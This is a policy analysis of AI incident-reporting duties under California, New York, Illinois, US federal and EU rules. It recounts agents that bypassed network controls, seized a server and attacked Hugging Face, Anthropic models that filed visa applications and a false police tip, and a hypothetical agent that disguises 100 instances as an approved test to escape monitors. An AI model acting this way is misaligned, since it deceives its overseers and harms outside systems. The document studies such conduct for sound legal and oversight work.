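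SB 53's narrowness was partly deliberate. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, and an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes SB 53 as taking "a very light-touch approach". A higher threshold spares companies and officials from handling large numbers of trivial reports. But the legal research group LawAI calls the threshold exceptionally high for a basic reporting duty that takes little effort to meet, and notes that governments would want the information before mass harm occurs. LawAI is right that filing takes little effort, since a report needs only a few facts. Deciding which of many odd events to report takes more work, and a clearer trigger would reduce that work more than a higher threshold does.

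### Whether the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable

The July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents is the best test of the definition so far. LawAI concludes that three of the four branches do not apply. No one is known to have died or been injured, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. On the fourth branch, LawAI accepts that the event may meet one or more of the elements, but is much less confident that it meets all of them.

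The first difficulty is proving deception. OpenAI's agents bypassed network restrictions, took administrator control of an internal server and left an unauthorized account on it. Bypassing a restriction is not in itself deceptive, although an unauthorized account can conceal who is acting. Investigators would need to show from the agents' reasoning or records that the agents meant to mislead OpenAI, or at least that their methods worked by misleading its monitors.

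The exception for evaluations probably doesn't help OpenAI, even if the company argues that it asked for offensive behaviour and got it. The exception covers only tests designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception that defeats the developer's controls. ExploitGym tested whether models could attack software, not whether they would deceive OpenAI or seize its servers.

Catastrophic risk is harder to judge. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and the law lists both kinds of conduct. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to the broadcaster KQED, which is decent evidence that similar agents with a different goal could do great damage. But these agents were seeking test answers, and the law requires a material increase in the risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar losses.

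California has taken the narrower view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives the reports, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the local news site Mission Local. His statement doesn't bind a court or the attorney general, but a company with a less serious incident can now cite it as a reason not to report.

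### The deadlines and the meaning of "discovery"

California's codified law, as reproduced on Counsel Stack, gives developers 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident" to report it. The law doesn't define "discovering", so the 15 days could start when employees learn the main facts (a strict reading) or when the company concludes that those facts amount to a critical safety incident (a lenient one). The grammar favours the lenient reading, because the developer must discover an incident of the defined kind, and one unapproved login or odd message may not be enough. But that reading lets a company delay reporting by investigating slowly or putting off its legal conclusion.

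The New York law reduces this problem by giving a developer 72 hours to report after it either determines that a critical safety incident has occurred or learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The text doesn't specify which of these sets the deadline if they fall on different days. The earlier one should, because otherwise a company could always wait for its own determination and the second trigger would have no effect.

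Illinois has an incident deadline as well as its better-known audit duty. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses only the second trigger, so the 72 hours start once the company has facts that would support a reasonable belief, even if nobody there has formed one. This is the clearest of the three rules, but it doesn't settle whose knowledge counts. Courts often treat what employees learn in their jobs as known to the company, so an engineer's observation could start the 72 hours before any manager hears of it.

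The Hugging Face dates show that the reporting deadline can vary widely depending on which of these readings applies. For comparison, the table assumes that the event was reportable and that all three laws were in force.

| Date treated as discovery | What OpenAI's staff knew | 15 days end | 72 hours end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Agents were using an internal server as a message board and to reach other parts of the network | 12 July | 30 June |
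| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of that server | 20 July | 8 July |
| 20 July | OpenAI's agents were probably behind the attack on Hugging Face | 4 August | 23 July |

The 15-day deadline was 20 July if counted from 5 July, or 4 August if counted from 20 July, the day OpenAI told Hugging Face of its role. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, one day after the first deadline and two weeks before the second, but a public announcement is not a report to Cal OES.

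The reporting period might have started by 5 July, before the more obvious date of 20 July, when OpenAI learned about the victim. The fourth branch, the only one that might apply, concerns what a model does to its own developer. If the agents deceived OpenAI to defeat its controls, that incident took place on OpenAI's systems, and responders had found much of the evidence by 5 July. The intrusion at Hugging Face, which began on 11 July, would then be a later consequence or a separate incident with its own reporting period. OpenAI could reasonably answer that on 5 July its responders saw a compromised server and had no reason yet to think of catastrophic risk.

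If the 72-hour deadline had run from 5 July, the report would have been due three days before the intrusion began. The report might not have prevented anything, because all three laws let officials review a report and pass it on but not order a shutdown. Still, a company that had to explain in writing why the event qualified would have needed to ask what its agents were trying to do. OpenAI's responders apparently did not ask this in early July.

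None of these deadlines starts running while a company is unaware of an incident, and the laws don't set a minimum standard for monitoring agents or searching old transcripts.

### The 24-hour rule

All three states set a shorter deadline for emergencies. A developer that learns a critical safety incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. This may not be the body that receives ordinary reports. The laws don't make clear whether the urgent disclosure replaces the ordinary report, so a careful company would make both.

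The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. The first and third branches require a death or injury, so a report under them could warn only of further casualties. The second requires that catastrophic harm has already occurred. Only the fourth could produce a warning before anyone is injured. If an agent gained access to a chemical plant's controls by an ordinary break-in at the plant, without deceiving its developer, the rule would not clearly apply until someone was hurt. The developer should still call the plant and the emergency services, and other laws may require it to.

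### What officials receive, and who else finds out

The states' reporting forms need only cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The laws don't require the developer to state how many instances ran, whether the weights left its systems, whom the model affected, or whether the operation has stopped. An official who needed to warn other organisations would have to ask for most of the useful facts.

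Developers may amend a report when they learn more, but the incident provisions don't require it. Officials could therefore have only a first report as incomplete as Anthropic's July account of its breaches, which didn't mention the deleted records. A deliberately false report might break other rules, such as the ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but an incomplete report made in good faith would not.

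| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; published safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Clock starts | Discovery of the incident | Determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | Facts supporting a reasonable belief |
| Recipient | Cal OES | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management and homeland security agency, and the attorney general |
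| First public summary | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Each state exempts the reports from its public-records law. California's legislature reasoned that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Confidentiality is sensible while a flaw is unfixed, and it may also make companies more candid. But the exemption doesn't expire when the danger has passed. The public gets only a yearly summary that combines incidents and leaves out names. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials may have to remove a lot of detail to keep the companies anonymous.

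Officials may pass reports to other parts of government. New York's office has particularly wide discretion and must consider sending them to the state attorney general. The laws don't require the developer or the state to tell the victims. A developer could therefore fully meet its reporting duty while a company remained unaware that an agent had entered its systems, unless a data-breach law or a contract required notice.

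### Summaries of risk from internal use

Large frontier developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, whether or not an incident has occurred. Summaries are usually due every three months. In California, a developer can set another reasonable schedule if it tells Cal OES in writing, while in New York and Illinois officials must agree to any other schedule. The webpage of Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes the California duty.

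This duty suits unauthorized operation better than the incident rules in one respect, because it covers unreleased models. Large developers must maintain a published safety framework that describes how they manage the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. If unapproved instances lead the company to revise its assessment, officials should receive the summary even if nobody was harmed.

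But the summaries describe assessments rather than events. If the company decides that the instances made no difference to catastrophic risk, it may have nothing new to summarise. Even if it has something new, officials might not hear about it for up to three months. Officials could use sufficiently detailed summaries to notice that a company's controls keep failing, but the summaries would rarely arrive in time to help contain a system.

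Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The audit covers compliance with the section of the law on safety frameworks and risk summaries. Incident reporting falls under a separate section, so the auditor doesn't directly check whether the company reported everything it should have. But the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so an auditor testing that process might find an unreported incident.

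### The three laws in the test case

For the 100 unapproved instances in the test case, assume that the model is a frontier model, the company is a large frontier developer, and some of the development took place in New York. Nobody knows of any harm, so only the fourth branch can apply. Whether it does depends on who or what started the instances.

| Explanation | Duty to report under the three laws |
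|---|---|
| An engineer skipped the approval | None, because the model deceived nobody |
| A leftover job kept restarting | None, for the same reason |
| An intruder used stolen credentials | None without death, injury or catastrophic damage, even if the intruder copied the weights |
| An agent launched the instances | Possible, if it deceived the company to avoid controls or monitoring and the behaviour shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

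On Monday morning the company probably doesn't have enough facts for a reasonable belief, because three of the four explanations would require no report. Suppose that on Wednesday at 15:00 investigators find that an agent opened the account in an engineer's name and labelled the instances as an approved test so that the monitors would ignore them. That is deception aimed at the company's oversight. The agent also started 100 copies and hid them while they worked unmonitored for nine days. This would also be fair evidence of increased catastrophic risk, and stronger evidence if the weights had left the account.

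In New York and Illinois, the report would then be due on Saturday at 15:00. In California, it would be due on the Thursday of the third week, 15 days after the finding. If the company argued that it discovered a critical safety incident only when a review committee concluded so the following Monday, it would claim a California deadline of Tuesday of the fourth week. Its lawyers would be unwise to rely on that later date, since the facts would not have changed since Wednesday.

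The 24-hour rule would apply only if the investigators also found an imminent physical danger, such as an instance controlling machinery or helping somebody prepare a weapon.

The company may prefer to send a short provisional report before it is sure the event qualifies, which would protect it if a court later chose an early starting date for the deadline. But the laws require developers to give reasons why an event qualifies, which is difficult when they only know that it might. The public-records exemption covers reports of critical safety incidents, but it is less clear that it protects a voluntary report of something that turns out not to be one. A company worried about publicity could use that doubt as a reason to wait.

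### Enforcement and proposals for change

At the end of September 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes it as part of a formal investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion and a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company. Bonta argued that developers are legally responsible for ensuring that their models don't carry out cyberattacks, including during testing. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing the requested information and had already notified affected organisations, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

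The subpoena isn't a finding that OpenAI broke any law, and the department's announcement doesn't mention SB 53. A case against OpenAI for failing to report would be difficult after Snow's statement. SB 53 also lets the attorney general penalise a large developer for violating its own published safety framework or making misleading statements about following it, even if no one was harmed. If OpenAI's framework promised controls that were missing in July, a case on that basis would probably be easier. Bonta could also use older laws on computer intrusion or business conduct.

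The Midas Project, a watchdog group, had already made a similar accusation in February 2026. It alleged that OpenAI had released a model with high cybersecurity risk without the safeguards against deception and sabotage that the company's framework required (Fortune, 2026). Neither matter appears to have led to a penalty under SB 53.

Singh reports in *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, leads a 15-state coalition that has also questioned OpenAI about the intrusion. The members named in the report, such as Texas and Utah, are not among the three states with these reporting laws, so they presumably rely on more general powers.

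The penalties alone are unlikely to deter a large developer. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company subject to it. New York's original penalties were ten times higher, at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. An investigation may worry companies more, because it can expose internal records and damage their reputations.

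*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, wants it to go further and thinks Newsom should have accepted the broader SB 1047. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that in September Wiener and the legislators who wrote the New York and Illinois laws also called on AI companies to negotiate an independently verified agreement on the pace of development. They described this as an addition to legislation, because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

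*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends SB 53 as a first step that will produce evidence for later policy, but adds that California must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The state will get little of that evidence if the best-known incident of SB 53's first year falls below the law's reporting threshold.

OpenAI has also asked for a stronger law, although it opposed SB 53 before the legislature passed it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). It wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, also calls for stronger protections against models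 that get round internal security controls. A monitoring duty would address the long delays before discovery. But the proposed definition of a serious incident concerns harm to third parties, so the company in the test case could still have nothing to report if its 100 unmonitored copies touched nobody else's systems.

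## United States federal duties and demands

As of mid-September 2026, no federal statute generally required AI developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that had not yet caused concrete harm, according to an explainer from the broadcaster CNA. Federal reporting laws each protect a particular group, such as investors or hospital patients, and apply when something happens to that group's money or data. A model that evades its monitor inside a laboratory may affect none of these groups. Congress had not passed a law to fill this gap, and the Trump administration had relied on voluntary commitments.

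Between then and early December, the administration demanded incident reports, published voluntary guidance and recommended leniency for some companies that come forward. None of these steps created a binding duty.

### The general laws that may apply

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Companies must make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident. The disclosure must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing and its likely effect on the business.

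The SEC defines an incident as an unauthorized occurrence on a company's information systems that jeopardizes those systems or the information on them. An agent's unapproved activity could meet this definition even if it caused no damage. But most early discoveries would fail the materiality test. Investors would rarely care about a hundred unapproved instances with no known victim, though they might care a great deal about a stolen copy of the company's best model. The rule also doesn't apply to most privately held companies, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were private when they disclosed their breaches in July.

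Data-breach laws in all 50 states require companies to notify individuals, and sometimes regulators, when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. The United States has no comprehensive federal version, but federal laws impose similar duties in industries such as healthcare and finance. Model weights are not personal information, so a company could lose its entire model without triggering any of these laws.

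The organisation that holds the data usually has the duty to notify individuals. If an agent copies a hospital's records, the hospital has to tell its patients, but it may not know about the intrusion until the agent's operator tells it. Federal health-privacy rules presume that improper access to patient records is a breach unless the organisation can show a low probability that the records were compromised, so a hospital that can't tell what the agent saw may have to treat the access as a breach. No comparable presumption applies to an AI company that can't tell what its own agents did.

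The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 is the closest thing to a general duty to inform the federal government. It requires CISA to write a rule for organisations in critical sectors such as energy, banking and information technology. They would have to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours.

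The reporting duty does not apply until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and later moved its target for the final version from October 2025 to May 2026. Mandatory reporting had probably not begun by the autumn. CNA's September list of existing duties doesn't include this one, and in November federal officials were discussing how to encourage critical sectors to report AI-powered attacks, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. This evidence is indirect, so a company should check the rule's status as part of its preparation.

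Even with a final rule, the Act would not require reports of most discoveries made before any damage. Its definition of a cyber incident excludes an event that "imminently, but not actually" jeopardizes a system or the information on it. Congress presumably wanted to spare CISA from reports of every failed attack, but the exclusion also exempts near misses, which are often the most useful warnings about an AI agent.

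| Law | Deadline | Who receives the report | What it misses when nothing has been damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC disclosure rule | Four business days after the company decides the incident is material | Investors and the public | Incidents too small to matter to investors; most private companies |
| Data-breach laws | Varies by state and industry | Affected individuals, sometimes regulators | Anything that exposes no personal information, including theft of weights |
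| Critical-infrastructure reporting law | 72 hours after a reasonable belief, once the rule is in force | CISA | Near misses, and incidents that are not substantial |

Government contracts can impose stricter duties. A standard clause in US defence contracts requires contractors to report cyber incidents within 72 hours if they affect systems that handle protected defence information, even if the effect is only potentially harmful. An AI company with such a contract could have to report an unauthorized agent before it caused any damage, but only if the agent reached those systems.

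Other federal powers apply after the event. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue a company for unfair or deceptive practices, such as advertising its safeguards while hiding known dangers. CNA suggests that the Justice Department could use existing fraud and computer-crime laws against a company that knowingly or recklessly allowed its system to commit a crime. These powers give companies a reason not to lie, but they don't set a deadline for reporting.

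### The White House demand

On 9 October 2026, the leaders of the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm. They called notification and remediation "not optional" and warned that they would not tolerate delay. The statement followed Anthropic's disclosure that its models had submitted visa applications and a false police tip. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) contains the full statement.

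President Trump had announced the Force five days earlier in a social media post quoted in Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*. He told it to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology official Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

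There is no apparent legal basis for treating the statement as a general reporting duty. A president can direct federal agencies but normally needs authority from Congress to impose new duties on private companies, and the Force's leaders cited no statute or regulation. They referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading laboratories, presumably the White House accord of 29 September, which is voluntary. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the executive order on terminology Trump signed the same day imposes no obligations on private parties and contains no penalties.

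Curi and colleagues note that the statement didn't explain how the government would enforce the demand or what penalties a company would face. It also left out most of what a company would need to comply. The leaders didn't define an incident, so it is unclear whether they want to hear about an agent that only evades a monitor. They didn't name an office to receive reports in general. "Immediately" could mean within an hour of the first alert or of confirming what happened, and in OpenAI's case those moments were weeks apart.

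Clayton's remarks support the view that the statement was a demand and not yet a law. On 17 October, he cited the visa applications to explain why the Force was considering mandatory reporting requirements, according to MeriTalk (2026). The Force would not need to consider these requirements if the statement had already created them.

Still, a company would be unwise to ignore the demand. Michael has threatened to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Losing foreign customers to export controls could cost a developer far more than a $1 million fine under state law. Ferguson's agency can also investigate companies that don't cooperate. On 5 November, the Justice Department announced its own AI task force, which coordinates enforcement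 and is the department's main contact with the Force, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

But this kind of pressure is a poor substitute for a reporting rule. A company can't tell in advance which event would provoke a response or whether a prompt report would protect it, so it may report only what is likely to become public anyway. Officials would also find it hard to treat a company they need as a supplier the same way as one they don't.

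### The 120-day mandate and later steps

The Force has 120 days to send Trump its recommendations. MeriTalk counts from the Force's creation on 4 October, which would make the deadline 1 February 2027. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, counts from 15 October, when the Force adopted its charter, which would make it 12 February. The deadline is only for advice, so companies will not acquire new duties on either date.

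At the October meeting, the Force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability". Michael took on designing a reporting system to warn the government early of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and other problems. The members didn't discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan (2026) cites in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The Force's remit includes improving the federal response with existing authorities, as STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports, so it may well recommend a system that still depends on cooperation.

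The Force took a softer approach when it met again on 12 November, urging federal agencies to allow at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility for companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, adds that the Force wanted clearer and less duplicative reporting requirements.

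Accounts differ on who would benefit. Bloomberg, as relayed by the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk, described the aim as encouraging AI companies to report serious incidents. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes relief for companies whose defences an AI-driven attack has overwhelmed. The newsletter's and CNA's accounts fit Geller's version better. If he is right, a bank that an agent broke into could expect leniency, but the agent's developer might not. Federal leniency wouldn't stop a state attorney general or a private plaintiff from suing.

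At the same meeting, Michael reported progress on national standards for developers' incident reports, but the Force announced no finished standard. On 3 December, the companies that signed the accord agreed on dates for auditors and internal controls. The White House statement summarised in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) doesn't mention a duty to report incidents.

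CISA, which handles reports of cyber incidents, is not part of the Force. Experts quoted in Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) think this could hinder work with infrastructure operators. If Michael builds a separate channel at the Pentagon, a company whose agent breaks into a power company may have to report the same event to CISA and through that channel, in different terms. The 2015 law that protects companies when they monitor for digital threats and share information about them was also due to expire in December.

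### Telling affected parties, the government and the public

The October practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA give companies more guidance than the Force's statement does. Practices 8 to 10 cover the three groups that an operator may need to inform.

Under Practice 8, operators should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, even if those systems were only a route to another target. They should also give the affected organisation's responders a timeline and transcripts. A transcript can show details that a brief notice would leave out, such as which password the agent used and which files it opened. Operators may have to remove other victims' data and details of unrepaired flaws before sharing a transcript. The agencies also want operators to share lessons with model developers, evaluators and infrastructure providers, who may be running the same faulty set-up for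 someone else.

Under Practice 9, an operator should first meet its legal reporting obligations, including any reports to CISA and law enforcement. It should then voluntarily share information about control incidents and near misses with NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. According to National Law Review, these voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without approval and why, and on any system it compromised.

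Filing the mandatory reports first makes sense if they are quick. If a company needs three weeks to decide whether a securities or data-breach law applies, it should contact the specialists in the meantime, and nothing prevents it from doing so.

Practice 10, on public disclosure, is the weakest of the three. Under it, operators should share information publicly when and where the law requires, on the timetable the law sets. Since no federal law generally requires public disclosure of a harmless control incident, the practice adds little to companies' existing duties. This restraint is arguably justified, because publicity can expose a flaw before anyone has fixed it.

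All ten practices are voluntary, and the agencies say they are not legal guidance. The existing duties mentioned in practices 9 and 10 remain binding under the laws that created them. National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, and the new definitions to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. A lawsuit could therefore rely partly on a company's failure to follow the practices, but a court would still have to find that the company broke some other duty.

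Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that useful reports are risky for the company that writes them. A candid account of what failed, and of when engineers knew, could help the next company avoid the same failure, but it could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove a case. Because the practices offer no legal protection in return, a company's lawyers may advise it to report only the minimum.

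### Bills in Congress

CNA describes a federal bill that would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". A separate Senate proposal would establish a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask AI companies for evidence that they are taking precautions against harm. Anthropic has also shared a draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals.

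The three proposals differ most in their triggers. The early-warning bill is triggered by the model's behaviour, so an agent that hid from its monitors could be reportable before it hurt anyone. Anthropic's draft would require developers to report "major safety incidents", and its scope depends heavily on how it defines them. The duty-of-care proposal would apply even without an incident. Officials could use it to ask whether a company monitors its agents or searches its records, which might shorten the long delays before discovery.

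Anthropic's draft would send reports to the Commerce Department. It would also require outside evaluators, registered with the department, to review each covered developer regularly and report any "imminent enumerated risk" within 72 hours. This is useful because an evaluator has less reason than the developer to put off a damaging conclusion. But an evaluator that visits periodically might learn of an incident only after the developer has dealt with it. The duty-of-care proposal also relies on the Commerce Department, but inquiries under it would not replace an incident deadline. CNA doesn't give a deadline or a recipient for the early-warning bill, and both would affect how useful its warnings would be.

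Anthropic's draft would also let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington to block a model's release or use if a catastrophe was foreseeable in the near term. The threshold is close to California's definition of catastrophic risk: over 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or damage above $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend the model. CNA mentions no power to order a halt in either of the other proposals.

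This power would rarely help with unauthorized operation. No publicly known incident has caused damage on that scale. The test concerns future risk, but officials would struggle to prove such a risk from an incident that had not yet caused harm. Court review protects developers from arbitrary orders, but it takes time, and an agent can cross several networks in a day. An order against the developer also wouldn't stop a copy on someone else's machine.

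Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. A company could then send one report under one definition instead of several, which would help especially in the first days of an incident. But the draft borrows language from California's AI laws. If it borrows their definition of a critical safety incident, it would apply nationwide a threshold that didn't cover the Hugging Face intrusion, and it might prevent states from lowering that threshold. A federal law could avoid this by setting a minimum that states may exceed. CNA doesn't report how the other two proposals would affect state law.

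The main argument for mandatory reporting is that people can't learn from incidents they never hear about. Hoefer argues that a shared collection of reports would show which controls keep failing and which alarming behaviours rarely lead to harm. Near misses, Hoefer adds, are especially useful for this. Evaluators could then test for behaviour that has occurred, and insurers could see which precautions work.

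Critics can object that vague duties produce many trivial reports and that fear of lawsuits makes companies less candid. The administration also worries about slowing development, and Clayton has called for candid exchanges that keep the government informed without holding companies back. These concerns support a short reporting form and some protection for honest reporters more than they support having no duty. Anthropic's proposal would also spare small developers, because it builds on a framework limited to companies that train very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion.

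Bills that the outgoing Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts 56 Democratic senators and at least 250 Democratic representatives in the new Congress. If every Democrat voted for a bill, it would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin sees signs that mandatory incident reporting to Congress could attract majorities of that size, but he favours strong AI legislation and acknowledges that the evidence is unclear.

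### The federal position in the test case

When staff find the 100 unapproved instances on Monday morning, no general federal law requires the company to tell anyone. It has no evidence that personal data was exposed, and it doesn't yet know enough to call the event material or substantial. The Force's demand might apply because the instances involve the company's model, but "incident" is undefined and nobody has been harmed. If the company suspects an intruder, it should call the FBI that day, because the FBI can ask the cloud provider to preserve its records.

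Suppose again that on Wednesday at 15:00 investigators find that an agent opened the account and disguised the instances as an approved test. The event is now a control incident under the October practices. The company should tell the cloud provider, whose platform the agent exploited, and any organisation the instances contacted. It should also send the two specialist offices a short account of what the agent did to avoid the monitors. These steps are voluntary, but the company may already be writing a similar report for New York and Illinois, so sending it to federal officials would take little extra work. The October practices don't call for a public announcement at this stage.

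A publicly traded company must also consider whether the weights left the account. If it concludes that they did and that the loss is material, it must inform investors within four business days. Missing traffic records make this decision harder. The company can't treat a possible theft as immaterial just because nobody has proved it, since investors may care about even a modest chance that a competitor has the company's best model.

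If an intruder launched the instances and copied the weights, the critical-infrastructure law could require a report to CISA by Saturday at 15:00, provided its rule is in force and covers the company. The company could close the matter without informing any federal body if an engineer skipped an approval or a leftover job kept restarting, and the instances did nothing else.

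## European Union rules and those of other countries

Two articles of the European Union's AI Act require some AI companies to report "serious incidents". Each article covers a different kind of company, and only one has taken effect. A voluntary code adds fixed deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The code counts a model's removal of its own weights as such a breach, whereas California, New York and Illinois list the loss of weights as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured.

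### The two reporting duties

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The provider is usually the developer. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Providers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. Where appropriate, they must also tell national authorities. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, but the Commission could not enforce it until a year later.

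Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device, to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. They normally have 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, but only ten for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* gave 2 August 2026 as the expected start date for the incident-reporting duties in Article 73 of the EU AI Act. National Law Review reports that an amending law, in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until December 2027, a bank whose credit-scoring agent exceeds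 its task does not have to report it under Article 73.

### The Code's deadlines

The Act doesn't specify how long "undue delay" is. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives companies that sign it a fixed number of days for each type of event, "save in exceptional circumstances".

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
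| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and exfiltration or self-exfiltration of weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadline for reporting a death is longer than the one for reporting a computer breach, presumably because a breach can still spread and officials may be able to help stop it.

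The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. It is enough that the model is reasonably likely to have caused the event, and proof isn't required. In the Hugging Face case, the report would have been due on 25 July if the period started when OpenAI recognised its role, or on 10 July if the agents' earlier takeover of OpenAI's own server was already a serious breach.

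The Code's definition of self-exfiltration covers "access or transfer of weights or associated assets" from secure storage, whether by the model itself or by an unauthorized person. A model that only gains access to its stored weights could therefore meet the definition, even if no copy reaches an outsider's computer.

The first report must cover seven points, as far as the company knows them:

- the start and end dates
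- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- the model involved
- the material that shows its involvement
- what the company has done or intends to do
- what it recommends that the authorities do

This is much more than the American state forms require. If the company doesn't yet have some of the information, it must say so in the report. It must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. A final report is due within 60 days after that and adds an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses. The company must keep its records for at least five years.

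An incident counts as resolved once the company has adopted measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. The company itself decides, at least initially, when an incident is resolved, so it could stop the updates while outsiders still have doubts.

Signatories must also look for incidents. They have to review sources such as police and media reports, social media posts and research papers, and tell users and other outsiders how to report a problem. These steps could shorten the long delays before discovery, although they would not have revealed an incident that nobody outside the company had noticed.

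### What signing the Code changes

The duty to report applies whether or not a company signs a code of practice. Under *Article 55*, providers may rely on a code "to demonstrate compliance" until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard written to match the law. Only the harmonised standard would create a legal presumption that a company complies, so the Commission can still challenge what a signatory does.

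A company that doesn't sign the Code of Practice can show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code's five-day deadline doesn't apply to it, but it must be able to show that it reported without undue delay, and the Commission could use the Code's deadlines to judge whether it did. A signatory that misses a deadline breaks a voluntary commitment, which isn't automatically a breach of the Act. However, missing the deadline weakens its evidence of compliance, and the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

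OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

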